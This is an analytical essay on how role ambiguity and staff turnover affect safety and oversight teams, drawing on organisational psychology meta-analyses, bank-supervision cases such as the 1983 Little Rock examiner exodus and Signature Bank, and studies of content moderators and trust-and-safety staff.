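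In the interview, Sawhney describes role conflict as a supervisor asking an employee to do a job one way and then, the next day, slightly differently. Perspectives on Leadership defines it more broadly to include clashes between a job's demands and the employee's values, such as having to mislead customers. Such clashes resemble the "ethical fatigue" that some responsible AI practitioners described.

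If the division holds for safety teams, a clearer mandate should improve their work more than their retention. A charter that gives engineers a purely advisory role may improve their advice, but it probably won't keep an engineer who believes the company is about to release something dangerous from leaving.

All of these figures measure intentions to leave. Actually leaving also depends on things like having another offer, so a stressor could strongly affect whether people want to leave and still be a rather poor predictor of who does.

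### Which comes first

Much of the evidence comes from surveys in which the same person describes her role and its supposed effects. If she has had a bad month, she may rate everything lower, including the clarity of her job and her own work. The table shows signs of this, since the link between ambiguity and performance is strongest when employees rate themselves and weaker when supervisors rate them or the measure is objective, such as sales. Jackson and Schuler found a bigger gap, with −0.37 for self-ratings, −0.12 for other people's ratings and −0.10 for objective measures.

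The link between unclear roles and poorer performance is weaker, but still present, when supervisors rate performance instead of the employees themselves. It may be stronger than the supervisors' figure in the table, because two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. When Gilboa and colleagues allowed for that disagreement, the correlation went from −0.19 to −0.24. Researchers cannot use supervisors' ratings to check intention to leave, since only the employee knows what she intends.

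Poor performance or a decision to leave may also come before the ambiguity. A manager who has lost confidence in an engineer may stop inviting her to planning meetings, and she will then know less about what he wants. Someone who has decided to resign in March has little reason to learn the priorities for April. Bad management may also cause the ambiguity, the poor performance and the departures. In Jackson and Schuler's data, employees with considerate leaders tended to report less ambiguity (a corrected correlation of −0.44) and less conflict (−0.42). An inconsiderate manager could leave roles unclear and also lose staff simply because he is unpleasant to work for.

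Following the same people over time helps establish the order of events, but the older meta-analyses contain little such data. Jackson and Schuler say that most of the studies they reviewed took measurements only once and do not allow clear conclusions about causes. Gilboa and colleagues used only the first round of measurements from studies with several rounds, and only the data from before the experiment in field experiments. This made the studies comparable, but it removed what they could have shown about the effect of changing a role.

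*Time versus nature* (2025) surveyed 101 full-time workers ten times over a year about the three role stressors and "illegitimate tasks", which employees feel they should not have to do. When the researchers analysed the stressors together, ambiguity and overload were associated with lower engagement at work. Neither ambiguity nor conflict was significantly linked to the intention to leave, but illegitimate tasks were.

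This finding challenges the idea that unclear or conflicting roles drive people out, but not decisively. A study of 101 people can easily miss a modest effect, and illegitimate tasks may overlap with role conflict enough to account for some of its effect. Tasks can feel illegitimate even when roles are clear. For example, an engineer who has to sign a safety report on a product she had no chance to test might know exactly what her role requires and still feel that nobody should ask it of her.

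The effects in the study also weakened over time. For engagement, the interval between measurements made little difference beyond about two months. A company that surveyed its safety staff once a year could miss most of the effects of an unclear reorganisation months earlier.

### Whether clarifying a role would help

Sawhney recommends orientation programmes that spell out what a job requires, more frequent feedback and regular short meetings between managers and staff. She told HCAMag that five minutes a month could be enough. The advice is cheap and sensible, and it fits older data from Jackson and Schuler. Of everything they compared with role ambiguity, feedback from other people had the strongest link (−0.58, from eight samples). Employees who took part in decisions also reported much clearer roles (−0.55).

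Formalisation, the extent to which an organisation relies on written rules and procedures, had a correlation of −0.49 with ambiguity but only −0.11 with conflict, and the second figure was compatible with no relationship. This fits the idea that a written mandate can resolve ambiguity but not conflict. However, the evidence is thin, as it comes from nine samples with 1,300 people, and the results for ambiguity varied widely between samples.

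People with more autonomy generally reported less role ambiguity (a correlation of −0.39), which bears on the argument that a loosely defined role gives specialists useful freedom. Perhaps managers have to know what a job is for before they can comfortably leave someone alone to do it. Senior employees may also have more freedom and understand the company better, although Jackson and Schuler found slightly more ambiguity at higher levels.

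None of these correlations shows that an employer who adds rules or meetings will get better work. In a stronger test, a company with, say, 40 review teams would clarify the mandates of 20 teams chosen at random and leave the rest unchanged for a year. It would then count the flaws each team found and the people who resigned. Random assignment would address the problem of bad managers, because both groups should have about the same number of them.

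### From ordinary jobs to safety work

Gilboa and colleagues included only studies that measured individual performance. People on a team with an unclear mandate can still have clear individual tasks, so they could score low on role ambiguity while the company's oversight had a serious gap. The meta-analyses are therefore better evidence about unclear mandates that make people's own jobs unclear than about unclear mandates in general.

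Performance is also harder to judge in safety work than in sales or clerical work. A salesperson's results are visible within months, and a supervisor can usually tell whether a clerk's work is accurate. A safety engineer who approves launches on time may get high ratings because the flaws she missed have not yet hurt anyone. A lower rating might mean that an engineer's work was worse, or that she was more careful than her supervisor liked, so a correlation between role ambiguity and these ratings would be hard to interpret.

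Workplaces also differ widely from the average. Gilboa and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between ambiguity and performance mostly falls between −0.44 and −0.04. For the quality of work, which matters more in safety reviews than the quantity, the range was −0.55 to 0.11, based on only eight samples. Safety work could plausibly be near either end. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Role Stress and Organizational Commitment* (Morrissette and Kisamore, 2020) also found that the link between role stress and employees' emotional attachment to their employer varied in strength by type of occupation.

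The effect may be weaker among safety specialists. *Intolerance of ambiguity as a moderator of the occupational role* (1990), another meta-analysis, found that the effect of role ambiguity depends partly on how well people tolerate ambiguity in general. Employers who advertise for responsible AI directors comfortable with ambiguity are presumably selecting for this tolerance, and research tends to attract people who like open problems. But a person could easily enjoy open technical problems and still hate not knowing whether they are allowed to delay a launch.

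Scarce feedback could also make the effect stronger. In Jackson and Schuler's data, feedback had the closest link with clear roles, and a team that guards against rare disasters gets very little feedback from events. Its engineers then have to infer what the company wants mainly from other people's reactions, and the reactions they hear most often may be from product managers who want to know when the work will be finished.

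## How departures erase institutional memory

When a member of a safety team resigns, the company keeps her files but usually loses whatever she knew and never wrote down. The loss may range from trivial to serious, depending on how many of her colleagues know the same things.

### Where an organisation keeps its knowledge

In 1991, James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson set out an influential theory of institutional memory, which they called organisational memory. They listed five places where organisations store it: individuals, culture (shared language and habits of thought), transformations (procedures for getting work done), structure (the division of work into roles) and ecology (the physical layout of the workplace). MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough*, an interview study that started from this list, also covered electronic information stores.

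In the email assistant example, the engineer who ran the forged-invoice test remembers why the company capped automatic payments at 200 dollars. Her colleagues may have learned to treat every incoming email as a possible attack, even if some never heard about the invoice. The release checklist may require a test with a forged invoice, and a particular manager may have to approve any change to payment limits. If the safety specialists sit near the payment engineers, one of them might overhear the plan to remove the cap.

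When the engineer resigns, the team at first loses only her memory of the test. But the procedures and habits that remain often preserve a decision without its reason. New staff can follow the checklist for years without knowing why it includes a forged invoice, until someone has to decide whether the step still makes sense for a redesigned product. They might then drop a step that matters, or keep one that stopped mattering two versions ago.

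Team members also remember who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory in the 1980s. It lets people specialise, because nobody has to learn everything if everyone knows whom to ask. Suppose one of the six specialists knows which payment logs are unreliable. When she leaves, the team loses that knowledge, and for a while her colleagues may each assume that someone else has taken over the logs. Her replacement may not know that a colleague two desks away understands forged invoices.

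*Manufacturing Productivity with Worker Turnover*, a study of a large consumer electronics manufacturer's supply chain, found that turnover on assembly lines made it harder for coworkers to coordinate, because it weakened their relationships and they shared less knowledge. Safety reviews are very different from assembly work, but they probably depend at least as much on asking colleagues for help.

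### What a written handover can carry

A handover note is good for recording facts the writer knows will be useful. It can list past decisions and the reasons for them, unsolved problems, failed approaches and the location of test data. It can also pass on some transactive memory by listing who understands what, although the list goes out of date as the people on it leave.

Judgement is harder to write down. After reading several thousand payment logs, an engineer may notice a suspicious one before she can explain what is wrong with it. A successor can learn some of this by working beside her for a month, but only if the company hires him before she leaves. Trust doesn't transfer well either. Her handover note can record a product manager's promise of early access, but the manager may not feel obliged to keep it for someone they don't know.

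A departing employee cannot know which small decisions will matter in two years. She will probably also leave out facts that are awkward to write down, such as that a certain director tends to hide bad results, or that her team rushed its last review. So even a legally required handover can look complete but omit what her successor most needs to know.

Where the company keeps a record may matter more than how long it is. The engineer who wants to remove the 200-dollar cap has no reason to search for a test report she has never heard of. But she would see a one-line note beside the cap in the software, explaining that a forged invoice once got through, when she went to remove it.

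### How quickly the people who remember leave

A simple model shows how much turnover a team's memory can withstand. Suppose every member has the same probability *q* of leaving in any given year, however long she has been there and whatever her colleagues do. Of the people who were present at some event, the expected share still on the team *t* years later is

(1 − q)^t.

With annual turnover of 15 percent, about 61 percent of a team's original members remain after three years (0.85³). With turnover of 45 percent, about 17 percent remain (0.55³). Tripling the turnover rate therefore cuts the number who remain by almost three-quarters.

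One person with a good memory may be enough, however. If *n* people were present, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − (1 − (1 − q)^t)^n.

If seven people know a fact and annual turnover is 45 percent, the chance that at least one of them is still on the team after three years is 1 − 0.834⁷, or about 72 percent. Working relationships are easier to lose than facts, because both people have to stay.

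| Annual turnover | Expected share remaining | At least one of seven remains | Two particular colleagues both remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61% | 99.9% | 38% |
| 30% | 34% | 95% | 12% |
| 45% | 17% | 72% | 3% |

*Results of the model after three years.*

The third column is reassuring only if all seven people knew about the event. If only the engineer who ran the forged-invoice test knew the reason for the cap, then at 45 percent turnover there is a 17 percent chance that anyone on the team knows it three years later. Telling one colleague raises the chance to about 31 percent, and telling three, which takes only a short meeting, raises it to 52 percent.

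In the model, turnover is constant and everyone is equally likely to leave. In many workplaces newcomers leave faster than veterans, which protects institutional memory. If four people on a team of nine leave each year and four newcomers replace them, turnover is 44 percent. With everyone equally likely to leave, one or two of the original nine would remain after three years. But if the team starts each year with four newcomers and five veterans, and three newcomers and one veteran leave, about three of the original nine remain on average, twice as many.

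Departures can also be concentrated among veterans, for example if experienced specialists get the best outside offers. If all four newcomers stay and four of the five veterans leave each year, turnover is still 44 percent, but the expected number of original members after three years is 0.2. A company that reports a single turnover figure for its safety staff therefore reveals little about how much they remember.

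The model also assumes that departures are independent, which is probably wrong. In *Collective turnover*, Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2016) combined earlier research and found a correlation of 0.35 between a unit's turnover and other changes in its personnel, such as transfers and dismissals. They interpret this as contagion, in which people start looking for other jobs because they see colleagues find better ones or have to take on the work of those who left. A shared cause, such as a bad manager or a pay freeze, could produce the same correlation.

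The effect on a team's memory is about the same whichever explanation is right. If departures come in clusters, the expected share of people who remain can stay the same while the risk of losing everyone rises. In the extreme case, all seven members of a team leave together or stay together. At 45 percent annual turnover, the chance that anyone remains after three years is then 17 percent, compared with 72 percent if they leave independently.

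Closing a team can also erase institutional memory, even where ordinary turnover is low. Suppose a team of seven with 15 percent annual turnover also faces a one-in-ten chance each year that the company will close it and dismiss everyone. The chance that somebody remains after three years falls from 99.9 percent to about 73 percent. If the company instead moves the seven to other departments, as some AI companies have done, they may still be available to answer questions, but new staff have to know they exist and what to ask them.

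All these figures count people, which is an imperfect way to measure memory, because someone who stayed may have forgotten the test and someone who left may be willing to discuss it.

### Turnover and performance

If departures destroy useful knowledge, organisations with higher turnover should perform worse. On average they do, but the difference is very small. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found a correlation of −0.03 between turnover and performance. Another meta-analysis, *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover* (Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht, 2013), drew 694 results from 82 studies and mostly found the expected relationships. A third, by Park and Shaw (2013), also found a negative link, but its strength varied by type of turnover.

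Only 29 studies appeared in all three reviews, which is one reason Hancock and colleagues combined and extended them in 2016. Across 121 studies, they estimated a correlation of −0.04 between turnover and overall performance. Turnover therefore explains less than 0.2 percent of the variance in performance, so a company's turnover rate by itself is almost useless for predicting how well it does.

The overall figure includes profits and sales, which depend on many things besides staff. Turnover correlated more strongly with outcomes closer to the work itself, at −0.22 for service quality and −0.23 for innovation. The correlation was also stronger for turnover among managers (−0.14) than among employees who supervise nobody (−0.05). The 2013 review by Hancock and colleagues found −0.12 for measures of quality and safety, although safety in such research may often mean workplace accidents. These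 figures suggest that turnover harms a safety team more than the overall average implies, but the correlations are still modest.

The link between turnover and performance also depends on how researchers measured it. Studies that measured turnover at one time and performance at another had an average correlation of −0.17, against −0.06 for studies that measured both at once. This would be consistent with the damage taking time to appear. But in studies that followed organisations over a longer period, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. Even a strong correlation would leave the cause uncertain, because staff may leave a branch that is already performing badly.

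Lower turnover may not improve performance. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance* reports a randomised trial in which the chief executive of a large retail chain asked some store managers to do what they could to reduce resignations. *Making Managers Matter* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2017), an early account of the trial, gives its size as 238 stores and 7,700 employees. Resignations fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, but sales did not change. The managers spent more time on their staff and less on customers, which may have cancelled out any benefit. Similarly, a head of safety who spends her week persuading people to stay has less time to review releases.

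Some harm also appears too late for a manager to connect it with a departure. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2022) linked factory staffing records to repairs and replacements among nearly 50 million mobile devices over four years of use, and identified worker turnover as an important and neglected cause of unreliable products. A factory manager who looked only at monthly output could have missed the problem, and a safety team's mistakes may take just as long to show.

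### Procedures as a substitute for memory

Consistent procedures can apparently prevent much of the damage from turnover. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, followed the American stores of a major retail chain for 48 months. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The researchers also compared stores by "process conformance", or how strictly managers held staff to the chain's standard ways of working. Rising turnover hurt performance a good deal where managers tolerated deviations, but did not hurt it where they enforced the standards.

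In Walsh and Ungson's terms, the strict stores kept more of their knowledge in procedures and less in individuals, so a new employee could follow the standard way of unpacking a delivery without knowing who invented it. However, managers who enforce procedures may also be better at training or scheduling. The study cannot completely rule out this alternative explanation because managers were not randomly assigned to stores.

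Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that consists of repeating known tasks. Some safety work fits that description. For example, a team could write a standard test for forged invoices and have a newcomer run it on every release. Deciding what to test when the assistant gains an ability that no previous product had is much less routine, and a strict checklist might discourage people from looking beyond it. Procedures can therefore preserve a team's solutions to known problems with fairly little effort, but finding new problems still depends on who works there.

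### When regulators lose their staff

A financial supervisor is a closer comparison for oversight teams than shops and factories are. In 1983, one in the United States lost most of its staff for reasons unrelated to the firms it supervised. The Federal Home Loan Bank for the ninth district, which oversaw savings and loan associations ("thrifts"), moved at short notice from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the bank's supervision department left rather than move. Most of the other 11 were low-level administrators. Two field agents had to monitor almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

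In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), Kandrac and Schlusche compared these thrifts with others that had the same regulations but still had their supervisors. Those that lost supervision took on much more risk. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), describes riskier lending, faster growth and more reliance on low-quality capital, all of which made failure more likely. Supervisors also took longer to close insolvent thrifts, which made the failures more expensive. Bank Director puts the total at about 24 additional failures and $5.4 billion in costs to the insurance fund.

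This case is strong evidence that losing oversight staff can weaken oversight, but weaker evidence about memory, because the district lost workers and knowledge at the same time. Two agents could not have properly examined almost 500 thrifts even with everything their colleagues knew. The extra risk-taking stopped two years later, after examiners arrived from other parts of the country. They presumably knew little about these thrifts, so having enough skilled examiners seems to have been sufficient. A company that loses its safety team might likewise recover faster by borrowing experienced reviewers than by reconstructing everything the old team knew.

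More recently, the US Department of Agriculture moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City in 2019. About 75 percent of the affected employees left rather than relocate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020). *Agency Relocations* (2022), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that both agencies' productivity fell temporarily. One of them, the Economic Research Service, produced fewer key reports while it was losing staff.

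Two years after the move, the size of the workforce and its output had largely recovered. But Agri-Pulse's *USDA needs to plan better for agency relocations, GAO says* reports that most of the staff were new and had less experience at the agencies than their predecessors. A count of reports would not show whether the new staff made more mistakes or missed questions that their predecessors would have asked, which is much harder to measure. A company that judges its safety team by the number of reviews it completes would have the same difficulty.

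Vacancies can weaken oversight even without a sudden exodus. Signature Bank of New York, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervised, failed in March 2023 at an estimated cost of $2.4 billion to the agency's insurance fund. According to BNN Bloomberg's *FDIC says Signature oversight hampered by lack of New York staff*, the FDIC's New York region had 61 posts for examiners of large banks, and an average of 40 percent had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020. The agency concluded that vacancies and skill gaps had lowered the quality of its work and delayed its discovery of the bank's weaknesses.

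According to a summary by the House Financial Services Committee (2023), 36 reviews led to a formal letter to the bank. In 24 of them, the letter took at least 100 days after the examiners had discussed their findings with management, when it should have taken 50 to 60. The staffing explanation comes partly from the agency's review of its own conduct, and a staff shortage is easier to admit than poor judgement. The same summary notes that the FDIC kept giving the bank a satisfactory overall rating until 2023, despite having downgraded its liquidity in 2017. It is unclear whether more examiners would have changed that rating.

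The FDIC's staff fell by a further 20 percent in 2025, according to the agency's inspector general, whom Alix cites in *Banks start fresh amid regulatory turnover*. In a 2026 survey, 35 percent of bank leaders thought their latest examiner was less experienced than those of previous years, including 42 percent of leaders at banks whose main regulator was the FDIC. Banks have their own reasons to complain about examiners, and it is too early to know whether the new ones are missing problems.

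### When some turnover helps

Some departures are good for a team. A person who is bad at the job may make room for someone better, and a newcomer may bring knowledge the team lacks. Because AI changes quickly, a specialist who arrives this year may know about attacks that did not exist when her colleagues joined. Old knowledge can also be harmful. A team that remembers how a previous model failed may keep testing for that failure long after it has stopped being the main danger.

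If turnover has both costs and benefits, performance could peak at some rate above zero, and a graph of performance against turnover would look like an upside-down U. Hancock and colleagues tested for a curve with data from 35 studies and concluded that one exists. But the average effect they found for the squared turnover rate was 0.004, which is close to zero. It was also positive, which in an ordinary equation bends the curve upwards. That would suggest that the harm levels off as turnover rises, not that there is a best rate.

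*Linking turnover to organizational performance* (Wynen, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2019) found better support for the upside-down U in 30 divisions of one public agency. The curve appeared for tasks with detailed rules and standards, which fits the results from the retail chain. When procedures contain most of the necessary knowledge, a departure does little harm and the team can benefit from a better replacement. But 30 divisions of one agency are a small base for a general rule, and the study doesn't establish the best turnover rate for an AI safety team.

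In the 2016 meta-analysis, turnover had a more negative association with innovation than with any other kind of performance the researchers measured, so the claim that newcomers bring fresh ideas has less support than one might expect. Perhaps people need to know the old ideas well enough to see their flaws before they can come up with new ones, or perhaps fewer people leave inventive organisations because they are pleasant places to work.

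Some staff movement can also benefit oversight work, because an examiner who spends years with the same bank may become too sympathetic to it. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, GAO thinks requiring the FDIC to rotate its case managers could help protect their independence. The FDIC already rotates the examiners who lead its inspections, and some countries require companies to change auditors for a similar reason. A safety specialist who has worked with one product team for five years could also be tempted to give friends on that team the benefit of the doubt.

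Planned rotation also avoids many of the problems that resignations cause. The employer knows the date in advance, so the old and new examiners can work together for a while, and the old one still works there if a question comes up later. The employer can also move people one at a time, whereas four people might resign in the same week.

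## Turnover in trust and safety and content moderation

Two groups do trust and safety work. Content moderators mostly work for contractors in countries such as India, Kenya and the Philippines. The in-house staff who write the rules and run enforcement are usually full-time platform employees in North America or Europe. People in the field often describe turnover in both groups as high, but there does not seem to be a reliable rate for either.

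### How long moderators stay

Contractors have the data to calculate turnover among their moderators but seldom publish the rate. Alorica, which runs moderation for other companies, advertises average attrition of 2 percent across its programmes without giving a period. If that is a monthly rate, annual turnover is about 24 percent, but if it is an annual rate, it would be surprisingly low for almost any job.

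Another contractor, TaskUs, has published more. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), by the company's own researchers, uses surveys of 311 moderators from May 2022 to November 2023. Only 131 of them had a survey from their 11th to 16th month in the job. Some of the other 58 percent had joined too late to reach that point, and the rest may have left or may have stayed and not answered the survey. The researchers could not tell these groups apart, so the figures do not give a turnover rate. All 311 had answered a survey in their fifth to tenth month, so the sample excludes anyone who quit in the first few weeks.

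The best independent figure related to turnover is moderators' average tenure. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Respondents had spent an average of 20.7 months in the role, compared with 51.8 months in an earlier survey that anyone could answer online. If the company's size were constant and everyone were equally likely to leave, the 20.7-month average would imply annual turnover of about 58 percent (12 ÷ 20.7). But 89 of the 160 had moved into moderation from customer support, so the short average may partly reflect recent transfers.

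Short tenures can also result from growth rather than turnover. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (2023), Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 members of an in-house team of about 40 in 2020, at a platform they call FanBase. Ten of the 19 had been there for seven months or less. But FanBase was hiring fast during the pandemic, and a team that had doubled in seven months without losing anybody would give much the same result.

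| Workforce | Figure | Why it is not a turnover rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alorica, contractor's own figure, undated | 2% average attrition | No period given |
| TaskUs, 2022–23, contractor's own study (Savio and colleagues) | 131 of 311 in the third survey | Mixes leavers with late starters and people who did not answer |
| One international company, published 2025 (Spence and DeMarco) | 20.7 months' average time in role, 160 people | Transfers and growth shorten the average |
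| FanBase, 2020 (Roberts and colleagues) | 10 of 19 there for seven months or less | The team was growing quickly |

*Published figures on how long moderators stay.*

Official records count moderators but don't show how many leave. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms report how many moderators they assign to each official EU language. A platform that replaced every moderator during the year could report the same number as one that replaced none. Lawsuits have a similar limitation. Facebook's $52 million settlement in 2020 covered more than 11,000 moderators, but that figure counts people with a claim and doesn't show how many had left.

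### Counting the in-house staff

Company totals for trust and safety staff are too vague to show how many people layoffs removed, or from which jobs. Meta had more than 40,000 people working on safety and security in early 2023, including 15,000 content reviewers, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink ‘trust and safety’ teams*. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites a Meta figure of 40,000 from 2025, about the same total despite several rounds of layoffs.

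The clearest figures come from Twitter, now X. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, he cut its workforce by half and its trust and safety team by nearly a third, according to Blackwell, who cites a report by Australia's online safety regulator. Trust and safety seems to have lost a smaller share of its staff than the company as a whole, although the two figures may not count contractors the same way. Carolyn, one of the professionals Shulruff and Menking interviewed, had a different impression of layoffs, saying that they touch every department but that trust and safety is "usually really gutted".

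The evidence on voluntary departures is mostly anecdotal. A former Meta researcher told Blackwell that many people on some of Facebook's safety teams lasted less than a year before changing teams or leaving the company. Robyn Caplan, who researches platforms, had heard that the largest companies had a serious retention problem and were hiring from one another. When an expert moves to another platform, she stays in the field, but her former employer loses what she knew about its products.

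### How a changing rule reaches the moderator

Several people work on a platform's rule before a moderator applies it. One of Blackwell's participants explained that a policy expresses what the company considers harmful, and that somebody then has to turn it into a series of steps for thousands of reviewers. The participant called the difference "the gap between policy and protocol".

Suppose a platform bans praise of violence because its policy staff want to stop people from celebrating attacks. The operations staff turn the ban into two questions: does the post show someone being hurt, and does the caption approve? A moderator in Manila then gets a video of a shopkeeper hitting an armed robber, captioned "legend". Both answers are yes, so she should remove the video under the operations staff's test, but the policy staff would probably leave it up. Moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds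 for a decision, and she does not know whether the colleague who checks her work will apply the two questions or the policy's intent. Her role is ambiguous in the strict sense because she lacks information about the standard she has to meet.

Frequent policy changes add to the problem. Jan Smole, who worked in moderation operations at Facebook and TikTok, described them to Blackwell as "unclear, everchanging, reactive". If the platform adds an exception for self-defence on Monday and the contractor's trainers explain it on Thursday, the moderator may spend three days making decisions that an auditor will later mark as wrong. Those marks can lower her pay. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that almost all moderators' pay depends partly on performance targets, with bonuses of up to a quarter of their total salary.

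Some of this vagueness begins at senior levels. Del Harvey, Twitter's former vice president for trust and safety, told Blackwell that nobody had a real definition of successful moderation at scale. Other participants thought companies kept their rules general to avoid offending anyone in a global market, which left moderators to settle the disagreements. For example, a word that many Australians use in ordinary conversation may be a misogynistic insult to most Americans.

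But a clear target can also produce bad moderation. Moderators in India interviewed by Tania Chatterjee often chose the items they could assess fastest, so some harmful posts stayed online and some inoffensive ones came down (University of Queensland, 2025). Participants in Blackwell's workshops likewise described moderators cutting corners to meet productivity targets. These moderators knew what their employer was counting, so a better explanation of the target would not have helped.

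FanBase organised the work differently. Its experienced moderators had to answer 500 reports a week, or almost five minutes per report in a 40-hour week. They could ask colleagues for a second opinion, opt out of certain kinds of material, and help write the rules. They once argued for an hour or two about false claims of election fraud, reached no firm conclusion, and eventually warned some individual users. The problem was still ambiguous, but the moderators knew they were entitled to discuss it and act on it.

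Even so, Roberts and colleagues found the work extremely taxing. They did not measure whether FanBase's moderators made better decisions or stayed longer than others. Their study is also not fully independent of Blackwell's, because its lead author, Sarah Roberts, had worked at Twitter and took part in one of the workshops.

### Distress, pay and conscience

Many moderators have reasons to leave that are mostly unrelated to unclear rules. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 24 percent reported moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly scored about the same as the weekly and monthly group, so daily exposure may matter most.

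The conditions of the job seem to matter too. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 166 moderators at an international contractor, then compared a second group of moderators with technology support workers. Shulruff and Menking summarise the study's finding as a combination of risks from exposure, working conditions and a person's own way of responding. Ambiguity could be one of those working conditions, but so could the pace of work or the lack of breaks.

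TaskUs's results look more reassuring. Its moderators' secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, barely changed as they gained experience. Their average burnout rose only from 17.5 to 18.7 on a scale from 10 to 50, then fell slightly. However, all of them had access to a resilience programme, and there was no comparison group without it. Moderators who found the material unbearable might also have left before the second survey, so these averages describe people who could tolerate the job for at least five months.

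Low pay can also lead moderators to leave for a small raise elsewhere, or keep them in the job because they can't afford a month without work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that outsourced Meta moderators in Ghana earn a base wage of about £65 a month; Meta told the Bureau that its contractors have to pay moderators fairly. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes a moderator without adequate health insurance who asked her company's full-time staff to help pay for a psychiatric appointment. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* calls for permanent contracts and an end to productivity targets for the most disturbing material, neither of which a clearer rulebook would provide.

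Moral injury is harder to separate from ambiguity. The term comes from research on military veterans and means damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) applies the term to both moderators and in-house staff. A policy manager who never sees a violent image can suffer moral injury if her company knows about a harm and could reduce it, but decides to spend the money elsewhere.

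Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, described a likely example of role conflict to Blackwell. Foreign governments asked her company to remove "fake accounts" that were really just critical of them. The company sometimes resisted, but at other times its leaders told staff to comply, and the staff felt morally conflicted. The instruction was clear, but it contradicted the team's purpose. A vaguer instruction might have been easier to live with, because staff could have interpreted it in a way that protected the accounts.

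Skeadas and colleagues make an argument but offer no new data on how common moral injury is or how many people it drives out. The newsletter Platformer observed in *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) that apparently no leader in the field had resigned over that year's policy reversals and talked about it openly. Some may have resigned quietly, and others may have stayed because they needed the income or thought their replacement would be worse.

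None of this research followed the same moderators over time to see which of unclear rules, distressing material, low pay or moral conflict best predicted who left. A contractor could do this fairly easily by asking new moderators about all four and checking a year later who was still there.

### What in-house staff say about their authority

Shulruff and Menking's study, published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in April 2026, is mainly about experienced staff. Between June 2023 and July 2024, they interviewed 47 people, whom they found at events and through other interviewees. Eighteen were directors, and 34 had at least ten years' experience. All but two still worked in the technology industry, in trust and safety or a related field, so the study is much better evidence of why people stay than of why they leave.

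Many of them liked the uncertainty of the problems. Rose said she loved them because they were "basically unsolvable". But feeling responsible for serious harm while having limited power to prevent it wore people down. Colleagues saw them as obstacles to new products, and several workers felt they could never really stop working. Cassie said she was free to take sick leave, but if she did not look at the material, many other people would see it.

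Location also affected how much authority staff had. Seema described offices in India and elsewhere in Asia with few senior leaders, where staff had only three or four hours' overlap with the United States even if they worked late. Companies had opened these offices partly to get local knowledge, but because of the limited overlap and lack of senior leaders, the people who knew a country best could miss the meeting where its rules were decided.

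Other researchers mostly agree that trust and safety staff lack power. Weigl and Bodó (2025), in *Trust and Safety*, interviewed 19 people in jobs ranging from moderator to executive and concluded that staff lacked the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs properly. Researchers disagree more about what the job is. Shulruff and Menking found that most of their interviewees wanted above all to protect users, whereas Graham Denyer Willis, after 64 interviews, argued that trust and safety professionals mainly protect their companies. Both could be true of the same team if it attracts people who want to protect users and then rewards them for protecting the company.

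Blackwell drew on a wider mix of people. She held six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 practitioners from technology companies, universities and civil society, who had a median of six years' experience in moderation. They listed obstacles to good moderation, mapped how it worked at the time, and planned improvements. Blackwell had worked at Meta and Twitter and recruited industry participants largely through people she already knew, which probably made them more candid but also made the group less representative.

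In one example Harvey gave, her role was clear enough, but her senior title did not give her the power to stop a launch. Dick Costolo, a former Twitter chief executive, had heard from friends that users did not need to block each other and that a "mute" button would be enough. Harvey thought it was a terrible idea, but Twitter made the change anyway and reversed it after about six hours.

There is less evidence about lost knowledge. Blackwell groups it with burnout and turnover, and her workshop participants describe exhausted colleagues and the difficulty of keeping experts. But none of the participants she quotes gives an example of a company losing knowledge it once had. It is still reasonable to expect such losses, since a team can lose knowledge quickly when turnover is high.

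A company can fail to use knowledge even when nobody leaves. Moderators see new kinds of abuse first, but contractors keep them apart from the engineers and policy staff who could respond. Roberts told the workshop that when platform employees visited a contractor, moderators did not seem free to speak openly, perhaps because of pressure from their managers. The moderators' work was also so fragmented that they might not understand the visitors' questions. Reducing turnover at the contractor would not by itself solve either problem.

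### Why companies cut, and what happened afterwards

Layoffs have broken up many in-house teams since 2022. An unclear role cannot explain a layoff in the way it might explain a resignation. Moran, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Trust and Safety?*, interviewed 20 professionals about this period, including people from gaming companies, online marketplaces and AI platforms. The interviewees described layoffs, reorganisations and narrower mandates, and attributed much of the change to political pressure and executives' new priorities. Like other professionals, they also described policy wording that did not fit real cases and a heavy sense of responsibility.

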